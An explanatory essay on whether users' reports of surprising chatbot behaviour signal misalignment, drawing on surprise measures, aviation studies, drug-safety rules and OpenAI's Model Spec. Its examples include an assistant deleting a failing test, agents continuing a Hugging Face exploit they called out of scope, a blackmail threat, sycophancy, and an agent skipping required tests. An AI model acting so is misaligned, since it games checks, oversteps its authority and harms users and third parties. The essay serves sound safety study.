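# User-reported surprise as a sign of misalignment in deployed language models

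## What surprise and misalignment mean

People who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often report that a model did something they did not expect. Some write to the developer, some post a screenshot, and many just type "why did you do that?" into the chat. Any such record is a surprise report. Developers and safety researchers have good reason to read these reports because some may be early evidence of misalignment, which roughly means that a model's training led it to do something other than what its developer or user wanted. But a model that works exactly as designed will also surprise people who misunderstood the design.

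When a user says "I did not expect that", we may learn a good deal about the model, or only what the user had been assuming. Telling these cases apart requires definitions of surprise and misalignment that do not refer to each other.

### Surprise, startle and annoyance

Surprise is a person's reaction to an event that does not fit their expectations, so it depends on the person as much as on the event. Itti and Baldi observe in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005) that the same data can carry different amounts of surprise for different observers, or for one observer at different times.

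In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through a simulated stall twice, inducing it in the same way each time. For one run, they told the pilots that a stall was coming; for the other, they led them to expect an exercise about sensory illusions. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when they did not expect the stall.

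The difference was in the pilots' mental model, meaning a user's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Landman and colleagues use the term "frame", and they warn that replacing a frame takes effort and that a person may replace one that no longer fits with another that is just as unsuitable. A user's theory in a complaint ("they must have secretly changed the model") therefore deserves less trust than the fact that something surprised the user. Aviation researchers call surprise at the behaviour of an automated system, such as an autopilot, "automation surprise".

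Startle differs from surprise. It is a bodily reflex to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, and Landman and colleagues point out that either can occur without the other. A loud bang can startle someone who knew it was coming, while a slow drift off course can surprise someone without startling them. Most surprises from a chatbot are presumably of the second kind, since text on a screen seldom makes anyone jump.

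Annoyance is harder to separate from surprise. *Am I Winning or Losing?* (2023) summarises appraisal theories, which hold that an emotional reaction depends mainly on whether an event helps or obstructs a goal. A user can therefore be annoyed without being surprised, as when a chatbot slows to a crawl every evening. An expectation violation, the mismatch between what someone expected and what they observed, can also be welcome. Still, the two feelings overlap. *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise* (2015) reports that researchers disagree on whether surprise is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, but finds growing indirect evidence that its first moments are unpleasant. An angry message is therefore weak evidence of an expectation violation.

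### Two measures of surprise

Surprise has no agreed mathematical definition. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counts 18, and begins with the example of someone who expects a warm morning because of the forecast, then opens the curtains to snow. The person might be surprised because their prediction failed, or because they must now trust the forecast less. The two standard measures of surprise correspond to these two explanations.

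Surprisal, or Shannon surprise, measures how improbable an observer considered an event before it happened. If the observer gave the event probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits. An event given probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one given probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how far the event moved the observer's beliefs. One takes the observer's probabilities for the competing hypotheses before the event (the prior) and after it (the posterior), and computes the divergence of the new set from the old: for each hypothesis, the posterior times log₂ of posterior over prior, all added up. Suppose an observer goes from 50/50 between two hypotheses to 90/10. Then

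0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

The result depends on the direction of the formula. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) notes that some researchers use the reverse direction. With the same beliefs, that version gives about 0.74.

A single event has both a surprisal and a Bayesian surprise. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot searches the web before it answers. She thinks a chatbot that searches would include a link 22.5% of the time, and one that doesn't would include a link 2.5% of the time. If a link appears, its surprisal is 3 bits, because its overall probability was 12.5%, or 1/8. By Bayes' theorem, her belief that the chatbot searches rises from 50% to 90%, which is 0.53 bits of Bayesian surprise. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) calls the other 2.47 bits perceived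 uncertainty, the part of the surprisal that gave her no information about whether the chatbot searches.

A random string can have high surprisal but almost no Bayesian surprise. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a password of 20 random lower-case letters. Any particular string has a probability of 1 in 26²⁰, or about 94 bits of surprisal. But every hypothesis she holds about the chatbot made that string about equally improbable, so her posterior stays close to her prior and the Bayesian surprise is close to zero.

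A string of random letters would surprise a user if it appeared in the middle of a recipe, but not if the user had asked for it. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) explains this difference with the "snow-screen paradox", which comes from Itti and Baldi. When static first fills a television screen, the viewer learns that something has broken. After that, the pixels in each new frame are just as unpredictable, but the viewer is bored.

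*Human Perception of Surprise* objects that surprisal uses "unlikely" as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for "unexpected". Bayesian surprise is a better proxy for what people feel, though not a perfect one. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, 2023), a summary of research at the driverless-car company Waymo, gives the example of a car on a highway with its turn signal on. The car may be about to change lanes, or the driver may have left the signal on by accident. Other drivers learn something when they find out which, but they aren't surprised, because they had both possibilities in mind. The same is true of the user and her link. The Waymo team built another measure that screens out such cases and responds only when a previously unexpected outcome becomes more likely.

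Nobody can compute these quantities from an ordinary complaint, because nobody knows what probabilities the user had in mind. Often it is unclear even what the user was predicting. Anikin (2026), in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, asked 195 listeners to rate how predictable some synthetic animal calls and noises were. Some said afterwards that they had noticed unpredictability both in the rhythm and in the sounds themselves, and had not known which to rate. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot "That was unexpected" may mean the content of the answer, its tone, or the fact that the chatbot acted at all.

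In the framework of Modirshanechi and colleagues, every measure of surprise uses an observation, a cue that helps to predict it, and the observer's belief. None of them includes a standard for what the system should have done.

### Anomalies

An anomaly is an observation that is rare or unusual relative to a reference set of data, whether or not it surprises anyone. For example, a conversation in Latin may be highly anomalous compared with the millions of others in a developer's data, but unsurprising to the user, who teaches Latin. A habit that a model shows in every conversation is not an anomaly in that data, even if it surprises each new user once.

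Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, make a related distinction between surprise and novelty. Novelty depends on memory, since something is novel if the observer has never encountered it before. Surprise requires a failed prediction, so people can be surprised by something they have seen many times.

Experience can also dull surprise at anomalies that deserve attention. As a Bayesian observer gathers data, each new observation changes their beliefs less. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the example of the J particle, which had an unusually long lifespan for its class. Under standard updating, that one observation would barely have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans. By this logic, an experienced user might dismiss a reply as a fluke when an investigator would want to see it.

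### Misalignment

Misalignment is behaviour that departs from a stated standard because of what the model learned in training. The standard may be the user's intention or a behaviour specification, a developer's published account of how its model should behave.

Other definitions are wider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is a surprise report, in which a user of an early version of a leading chatbot received a message that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses an even looser definition, counting a system as misaligned whenever its traits differ from those workers would have preferred,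 for instance when it is imaginative and lawyers wanted it practical. Such differences are reasonable to study, but if a disappointed user is already a case of misalignment, it makes no sense to ask whether the disappointment is evidence of it.

The standard for misalignment also has to be set before the outcome is known. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that one cannot infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because people reconstruct their intentions after the fact and can then call almost any bad result "unintended". He draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Surprised users can make the same mistake. For example, a user who never considered whether an assistant might rename her files can easily conclude, after it does, that she had intended it not to.

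Großmann doubts that "human values" can supply a stable target, since they conflict and change. He may be right, but judging a single report requires only a target that someone fixed before the model acted, and he accepts that narrow, explicit targets of this kind are possible.

The words "because of what the model learned in training" exclude several other kinds of failure. In a capability error, the model tries to do the right thing but lacks the skill or knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), calls the harmful cases "mistakes" and gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The paper reserves "misalignment" for harm that the system causes knowingly, against the developer's intent, though it counts even a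 learned, "instinctive" bias as knowing. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fits this definition. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents involved, which noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and argued for continuing because its peers were doing it.

Ordinary cases are harder to classify. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), the Washington think tank CSIS classifies hallucination, where a model accidentally gives false information, as an ordinary error. Yet its example of mundane misalignment is a model that tells you to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic, which looks like a failure to understand what a car wash is for.

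A failure that repeats consistently can be a clue to misalignment. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes failures in which a model consistently pursues the wrong objective from failures that vary between attempts, which it compares to industrial accidents. A chatbot that praises every poem it sees is a better candidate for misalignment than one that gets a sum wrong one time in five. Consistency doesn't prove misalignment, however, because a model can also be consistently bad at something it never learned to do.

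A software fault, such as an app losing half an answer because the connection dropped, does not involve the model's aims. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "pure malfunction" for system errors and software failures without misalignment. The term also covers the strange replies that the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave when prompts contained certain odd strings.

Misuse is when a user deliberately gets a model to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The user's and developer's intentions conflict in these cases, so calling the model "misaligned" means little without specifying whose intentions are the standard. For example, a model that refuses to help a burglar follows the developer's intentions but not the user's.

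### Four combinations and two readings

Since surprise and misalignment have separate definitions, all four combinations can occur.

| | Misaligned | Not misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | A coding assistant, told to make a failing test pass, deletes the test. | A chatbot correctly gives last night's football score to a user who thought it could not look things up. |
| **Not surprising** | A chatbot praises a weak poem, just as the poet hoped. | A chatbot converts ten miles to sixteen kilometres. |

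The weak poem is a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Misalignment can also escape notice when it develops gradually. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* (2022) conjectures that people are less sensitive to slow change because each step differs too little from what they already believe. A chatbot that became slightly more flattering every month could end up far from its specification without ever surprising anyone.

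The usefulness of surprise reports depends on how real interactions are distributed across the table, and there are two competing views of this. One is that surprise tracks misalignment, because regular users learn what a product is supposed to do and should notice when it does something else. OpenAI has applied a related idea. In a January 2026 post on its Alignment Blog, it described using shifts in users' sentiment as "a general signal for detecting potential misalignment", with AI models as the judges. When it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, it attached six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior", grouping unexpected behaviour with misalignment. Sentiment is a rougher signal than surprise, though, because a person who grows discouraged while discussing a difficult situation may be reacting to the situation rather than to the model.

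On the other reading, surprise reflects miscalibrated expectations, meaning ones that differ systematically from how the system behaves. A user may have formed them from last year's version, a competitor's product or films. The framework of Modirshanechi and colleagues allows for this, since the observer's picture of the world need not be accurate.

If surprise tracks misalignment, reports should concentrate on behaviour that fails a standard fixed beforehand, and experienced users should keep reporting that behaviour for as long as it lasts. If surprise tracks miscalibrated expectations, reports should fall as users get used to an unchanged model and jump after any noticeable update, even one that improved the model. Both explanations surely hold for some reports. We need evidence to estimate the proportions, which depend partly on the base rate of misalignment, meaning how common it is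 whether or not anyone reports it.

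## Choosing the standard for judging a surprising behaviour

A reviewer can't work out what share of surprise reports reflects misalignment without first choosing a standard to compare the reported behaviour with. Without one, the user's expectation becomes the standard by default, and every report counts as misalignment because each describes behaviour the user didn't expect.

A surprising behaviour can be judged against four main standards: what the user asked for, what would be good for the user, what the developer's specification requires, and what would be good for other people it affects. These standards often conflict. Suppose a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit tells an assistant with access to her email to write to him and call him a crook. She has forgotten that she needs a reference from him next month, but the assistant can see this in her inbox. The table applies each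 standard to three things the assistant might do.

| The assistant... | Her request | Her interests | OpenAI's Model Spec | The landlord's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sends the insult as she dictated it | Met | Harmed | Doubtful | Harmed |
| sends a politer message without telling her | Not met | Served | Breached | Served |
| mentions the reference and asks whether to send | Met if she confirms | Served | Met | Depends on her answer |

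The Model Spec covers a similar case. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the latest version about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this with the user, but it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Secretly sending a politer message would break this rule. Sending the insult without comment is harder to judge, because OpenAI wants the model to raise such points only "when appropriate".

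The polite message would probably surprise the tenant most. It served her interests but breached the specification, and a reviewer can't tell from her surprise which of those matters more.

A reviewer can judge a surprising behaviour against the user's request, the user's interests, or the interests of people outside the conversation, but each standard has a weakness. The request is easy to check because it is in the transcript, but users leave out most of what they want. The reviewer has to guess at the user's interests, usually after seeing how things turned out. Effects on people outside the conversation are hard to judge because those people usually appear in the transcript only as the user describes them.

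For most reports, the developer's specification is the best place to start. The developer set it before the model acted, anyone can read it, and it usually includes parts of the other standards. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one purpose of the spec is to give people a public target that helps them tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and they should be able to point to its text when a model surprises them. A breach shows that the model did something its developer did not want, but the specification may be badly written, so compliance doesn't show that the behaviour was good for anyone.

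The reviewer also needs the document published by the model's own developer. For Claude, this is Anthropic's constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces it and warns that the model's outputs might not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, so a reviewer of a complaint about Claude may have to argue more from reasons than from rules. Rules also need interpreting. When OpenAI uses AI models to grade answers against its Model Spec, it gives them a short rubric for each prompt, such as "the ideal answer is a single haiku, and anything else fails". These rubrics made the grading more accurate, although in theory the specification should be enough.

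### How drug safety defines "unexpected"

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Patients report many kinds of reactions, and regulators need to identify those that provide new information. In the mid-1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted a common guideline, ICH E2A, which defines an adverse reaction as unexpected if its nature or severity is not consistent with the product information. That information is the investigator's brochure for a drug still in trials, and generally the official labelling for a drug on the market.

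A reaction is "expected" if the drug's label lists it and "unexpected" if the label omits it, regardless of how the patient feels about it. For example, nausea listed on the label is "expected" even if it surprises the patient.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rule for marketed drugs is quite strict about comparing reactions with the label. In the rule's example, the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, and the death of part of a patient's liver is unexpected because it is more severe. A reaction that pharmacologists could have predicted from the way the drug works is also unexpected until the label includes it. Companies must report reactions that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days, so the definition separates urgent reports from the rest, but it doesn't help with the many reactions that nobody reports.

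A label lists harms that a product is known to cause, so the closest match for a language model is the system card, a document that developers publish alongside a new model to report how it did in tests, including the failures they found. The behaviour specification instead describes how the model ought to behave. If the card reports that the model sometimes invents sources, then an invented source is "expected" in the regulators' sense, even though it breaches a specification that requires honesty. A reviewer therefore has to ask separately whether the behaviour was already known and whether it was acceptable. Breaches that no document lists deserve attention first.

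Release notes describe changes made after launch. An entry for 4 February 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records that the company had unintentionally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on its "Extended" setting in January. A reviewer can use this entry to match a January complaint about hasty answers to a known fault that came from a setting rather than from the model's training.

The analogy fails in several ways. A drug has the same label for every patient, but the correct behaviour for a model depends on the conversation. Many of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and the businesses that build products on the model can override, and users often can't see a business's instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's assistant declines a request for sports news. This might well surprise the user, but the assistant is following the spirit of the app maker's instructions.

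Regulators also review drug labels, but AI developers write their own model specifications. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

The fairest standard for judging whether training went wrong is the version of the specification that the model was trained on. OpenAI published at least five updates to its Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, and usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. A model can therefore break a rule it was never trained to follow. The October 2025 version addressed this by instructing each model to follow the version it was trained on. However, a user who complains will rarely know which version that was.

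### What the Model Spec requires on side effects and uncertainty

The latest version of the Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI added sections on side effects and autonomy in September 2025, when its models were starting to act as agents, carrying out tasks such as booking travel or editing files instead of only replying.

OpenAI (2025) set these rules out in detail in the October 2025 version. OpenAI told the model to minimise "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. The model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse and try to limit any damage from irreversible ones, for instance by making a backup. If a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, a compliant assistant offers to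 show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

That version also required the user and the assistant to share a clear understanding of the task's scope: which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. The assistant could not go beyond this scope without approval, even if doing so seemed best for the user.

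The October 2026 version moved the section on side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports a response from Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change means a reviewer also needs to check whether the user waived the protection, perhaps by telling the agent to stop asking for permission. A related rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat its side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

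Under the October 2025 version, a model that was uncertain should make a safe guess where it could, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. An agent had to be more careful and limit the expected harm from any misunderstanding it could not undo. But OpenAI did not want constant questions, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything out of habit.

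The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps the same general approach. According to the German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than silently decide, when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user may complain that the agent stopped to ask about a bill it had paid for months, but the agent worked as intended.

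### Is an unannounced side effect already a breach?

A user's surprise at a chatbot's answer does not affect whether the answer is right. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will be surprised to read "Canberra".

With agents, surprising the user is arguably much closer to being a violation in itself. The user's understanding is part of the standard, since OpenAI required a "mutually understood" scope to prevent harmful surprises. An agent that does something the user had no idea it might do has arguably already left that scope, and the user's surprise is good evidence that they hadn't agreed to the action.

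The argument is right that surprise counts for more here, but wrong to treat it as sufficient. OpenAI's "bad surprises" involve lasting harm, so an agent that creates a temporary file and removes it a minute later has not caused one, even if the user is puzzled. The product's design can also determine what the agent is allowed to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user has turned on an option to apply code changes automatically, and the assistant edits the code directly. A user who had forgotten about that option would be surprised even though the agent stayed within its limits.

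Some breaches do not surprise anyone. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives her income and social security number and asks about a tax credit. The assistant finds a web page that recommends checking eligibility through a link with both numbers written into the address. Opening that link could send her private data to whoever runs the site, and she might never find out.

An unannounced side effect is a breach if it was harmful enough and the user had not authorised it, whether or not anyone noticed. A report of surprise gives some evidence about whether the user authorised the effect. A reviewer can check this against the agent's settings, instructions and log of actions, which is often easier than deciding whether a piece of advice was good.

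### Two cases from ChatGPT conversations

Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (OpenAI, January 2026), a post on users' sentiment, compares AI judges' findings with the Model Spec. Two of the published cases show why the choice of standard matters.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program that runs in a spreadsheet) to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request was unclear about whether to delete only the cells in certain columns or the entire row. ChatGPT assumed the entire row and supplied the code without a backup or a request for confirmation. The user ran it, then reported with surprise and annoyance that it had deleted all of their data.

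ChatGPT wrote a macro that deletes whole rows, which was one possible reading of the request, so it did nothing clearly wrong if judged by the request alone. But it plainly failed the user's interests. Sheahan classes the behaviour as a "minor violation" of the Model Spec's rule on considering uncertainty, stating assumptions and asking questions. ChatGPT might have complied with that rule by adding one sentence to warn that the macro would remove whole rows.

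Sheahan points out that the mistake became apparent only after the user ran the code, which raises the worry about hindsight from Großmann's work. But the request was ambiguous from the start, so ChatGPT could have spotted the ambiguity. If the user had clearly asked for whole rows to be deleted and had forgotten what else was in them, the surprise and the lost data would be the same, but the case for a breach would be much weaker.

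Even a clear breach would not show whether the cause was misalignment or a mistake. The October 2025 version listed "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate risks, and gave as an example of misaligned goals an assistant that deletes every file when the user asks it to "clean up my desktop". The October 2026 version combines the two as failures originating with the model. Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep them separate, which seems right for this purpose.

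In the other case, a user seeking dating advice wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT went along with requests for escalating tactics. The AI judge noticed the case because the user grew anxious, having tied their self-worth to getting a reply from her. But the rule ChatGPT broke, against "negativity toward individuals", was meant to protect the girl.

ChatGPT met the user's request but failed by the other three standards. Nothing in Sheahan's account suggests that this surprised the user, who got what they asked for. The user's anxiety happened to hint at the breach. If the girl had replied quickly, the user might have been delighted, and their mood would have given no sign of the same breach. The girl presumably didn't know that ChatGPT was involved, so she couldn't have reported it. A reviewer who looked only at what the user wanted would have overlooked her. The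 latest Model Spec gives such people more prominence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of those values, care, as including attention to the circumstances of those affected.

### When the specification is silent

When a report describes behaviour that no rule seems to cover, the reviewer should first look for a general rule that applies. The rule on uncertainty was enough to judge Sheahan's spreadsheet case, without a clause about spreadsheets. OpenAI now relies more heavily on this approach. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

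General values cover more cases than specific rules, but they leave more room for disagreement about how to apply them. OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that one reader can write an answer that another will recognise as clearly following or breaking them. "Act with care" will often be too vague for that. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the examples in the latest version have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases. A sensible check is to give the same report to two reviewers separately. If they cite different passages and reach opposite verdicts, the specification has not settled the case.

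When the developer's rules don't cover a behaviour, the reviewer should record a gap. Calling the behaviour misaligned under a rule written afterwards would be judging in hindsight, and treating the report as the user's mistake would discard useful information. For instance, a reviewer looking at an agent's unwanted purchase in August 2025 had no section on side effects to cite. The purchase could still be misaligned by another standard, such as the user's instruction not to spend anything.

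Gap reports help the people who write the specification. OpenAI lists public feedback about confusing cases and failures among its reasons for making changes. Sheahan suggests that starting from the effect on users can help find areas where the Model Spec gives less guidance.

But revisions can also make breaches disappear. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document is reasonable if the rule was bad, but the number of breaches can then fall without the model improving. In another of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, until the user told it to stop. Sheahan called this borderline non-compliance with a rule against redundant text. In October 2026, OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules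 on style, so a reviewer who received the same complaint a month later might find no rule to judge it by, even if the model had not changed.

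## Measuring what users expected

A reviewer can learn from a specification what the model should have done. To decide whether a surprise came from the model or from the user, the reviewer also needs to know what the user expected, and users seldom say this in their complaints.

Researchers have asked people afterwards what they expected, manipulated their expectations in advance, and inferred expectations from follow-up messages. All three methods are useful, but people's memories of what they expected can change once they know what happened. The best evidence is a prediction written down before seeing the output.

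### Expectancy violations theory

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon proposed expectancy violations theory in the late 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands closer or further away than they expected. Researchers later extended it to other social behaviour. According to the theory, a violation draws attention to the person who committed it, and the other person then judges it as welcome or unwelcome. This judgement depends on both the act and who did it. A welcome violation should leave a better impression than behaviour that matched expectations, and an unwelcome one should leave a worse one.

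The theory also separates predictive expectations, about what usually happens, from prescriptive ones, about what ought to happen. A user may predict that a chatbot will open with a compliment and still think it shouldn't. When it does, she is annoyed but not surprised. "I expected better" could therefore mean that the model did something new, or that it did the usual thing and she is tired of it.

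Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, applied the theory to 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from their ChatGPT histories. Following later work by Burgoon, they defined four conditions by whether a result was expected and whether it was favourable. One is "negative confirmation", a bad result that the student expected. An apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor that a student would return the following week, ahead of every kind of completed task. Rewording prompts and expressing frustration predicted that students would give up.

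Ammari and colleagues conclude that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT acknowledges a failure and repairs it. They may be right, but chatbots tend to apologise after someone objects, and the students who object may already be more committed. Either way, a developer who reads chat logs will see less from students who left after a failure.

Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for measuring expectations. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), users of chat-based search rated each exchange as below, meeting or above their expectations. The share of exchanges rated below expectations correlated only weakly (−0.14) with satisfaction over the whole session. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025), 16 people tried four search chatbots that revealed different amounts about how they worked. Revealing more made expectation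 violations more consistent but lowered satisfaction.

Degachi and colleagues also found that most participants' mental models were too abstract to explain any single search. Some pictured the chatbot's source of information as both a loose mass of text and a structured database. Asking such a user "what did you expect it to do?" after a surprise may prompt them to invent an answer.

Welcome violations create a different gap in the evidence, because few people complain about a pleasant surprise. Developers heard from users who disliked GPT-5's tone, but users who found it a relief had little reason to write in. Some pleasant surprises are also breaches, as when a user thanks a coding agent for finishing an afternoon's work in two minutes even though it skipped tests that her company requires. Such cases are one source of invisible failures, in which the user gives no overt sign that anything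 went wrong.

### What pilots blamed for their surprises

Aviation researchers have studied automation surprise since the 1980s and have surveyed how often it happens in routine work, which chatbot researchers mostly have not done. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, questioned 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year, and one serious enough to report every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

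*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used the same survey to examine causes. When asked to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 180 pilots described an event. In 90% of the events the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event damaged an aircraft. Afterwards, 59% of the pilots trusted the automation as much as before.

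The pilots could tick several causes, and 63% ticked "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker read this as a lack of understanding. They point out that "malfunction" could mean that the system did what its designers intended but the crew misunderstood it, that the system ran correctly but did not do what its designers intended, or that the system was broken. They argue that design errors and breakdowns should be rare because aircraft systems must pass demanding certification, so the crew's misunderstanding is the most likely explanation.

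This argument is plausible, but they worked from questionnaires and checked no technical records. They also cite the share of pilots who blamed their own lack of knowledge, which was only 19%. Another 38 pilots blamed too much trust in the system. The paper reports this as 12%, which is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots ticked, but 38 is 21% of the 180 events. If the 19% is a share of events, as the 63% is, then pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

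A study of American incident reports supports part of their reading. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 reports from 2012 in which automation had surprised an airline crew, and identified a trigger in 213. Pilots' actions triggered 66% of these, often a mistake in programming the flight computer after an instruction from air traffic control. The automation or another technical system triggered 24%. They report that in a further 13%, the pilots made the mistake while coping with an equipment problem.

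Equipment trouble therefore played a part in about 37% of the American cases, while 63% of Dutch pilots named a malfunction. If the two groups were comparable, at least two-fifths of the Dutch malfunction claims would be wrong, but more than half could be right. The comparison is loose because crews file incident reports about unusual events, while the Dutch survey covered everyday ones. Trippe and Mauro also had trouble verifying malfunctions because pilots often wrote that they had called maintenance but rarely wrote what maintenance found.

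Pilots do misunderstand automation that is working properly. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain surprising events in which the automation had functioned properly. Of the pilots, 83% gave only acceptable explanations for an aircraft that overshot the radio beam leading to the runway, compared with 21% for one that missed its altitude limits during an automated descent. Flight experience made no difference to the quality of the explanations. Since De Boer and Hurts found that experienced pilots are surprised less often, pilots may learn from experience what the automation will do without learning why.

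Faults can be more common than certification suggests, and a fault and a misunderstanding can occur together. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam, killing nine people. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, classed the accident as an automation surprise. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), a faulty altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, and the system that controls engine thrust cut the power as if the plane were landing. Nothing in the crew's manuals or training would have let them understand the problem. They also failed to react to the falling speed until a stall warning went off.

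That altimeter had failed before. In *Turkish airliner crashes at Schiphol*, pilots' forum member Safety Concerns (2011) quotes the Safety Board's finding that the aircraft had recorded 148 false heights in ten months and 1,143 flights. Pilots had reported only a few of them. In two incidents shortly before the crash, the crews filed no report because the fault did not recur on the return flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they retry a prompt and get a good answer.

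De Boer and Dekker are probably right about a large share of the malfunction claims, but their argument doesn't apply well to language models. A system that runs correctly without doing what its designers intended is a rare design error in an aircraft, but may well be misalignment in a language model. No regulator certifies a chatbot's behaviour as strictly as an autopilot's, so a reviewer has less reason to assume that a user who calls the model "broken" misunderstood it, and has to check the logs.

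### The human generalization function

Surveys of past events depend on memory. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) instead asked people in advance what they expected. Each respondent read a test question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

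For instance, someone might give a model a 60% chance of solving an arithmetic problem, see it answer a college physics question correctly, and raise the estimate to 85%. The same physics answer would probably not change their estimate for a question about Japanese literature. Vafa and colleagues call the rule that people follow here the human generalization function. If b(x) is a person's belief that the model will get question x right, and b(x | x′) is that belief after seeing the model's answer to question x′, then the change is

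Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x),

or 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 in this case.

The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks. Most people didn't change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers trained a program to pick pairs that were more likely to change someone's mind. They could also predict from the text of the questions whether a belief would change, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, did this better than larger and newer models. People's expectations therefore follow patterns, so a developer might be able to anticipate some surprises without interviewing anyone.

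A more capable model can therefore disappoint its users more. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that always get arithmetic right. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at the easier single-variable kind. Suppose a user tries both, correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics. If she gives A only arithmetic, it gets 100% right. Although B can answer everything A can, it gets 67% right if she gives it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects.

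They found signs of this in real models. When the stakes were high, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident. GPT-4 is long out of date, but users of current models presumably still assume that a model that can do hard tasks can do easy ones. A user who has watched a model prove a theorem will be surprised when it miscounts the guests on a wedding list. That surprise comes from a capability error and a natural but mistaken inference, neither of which is misalignment.

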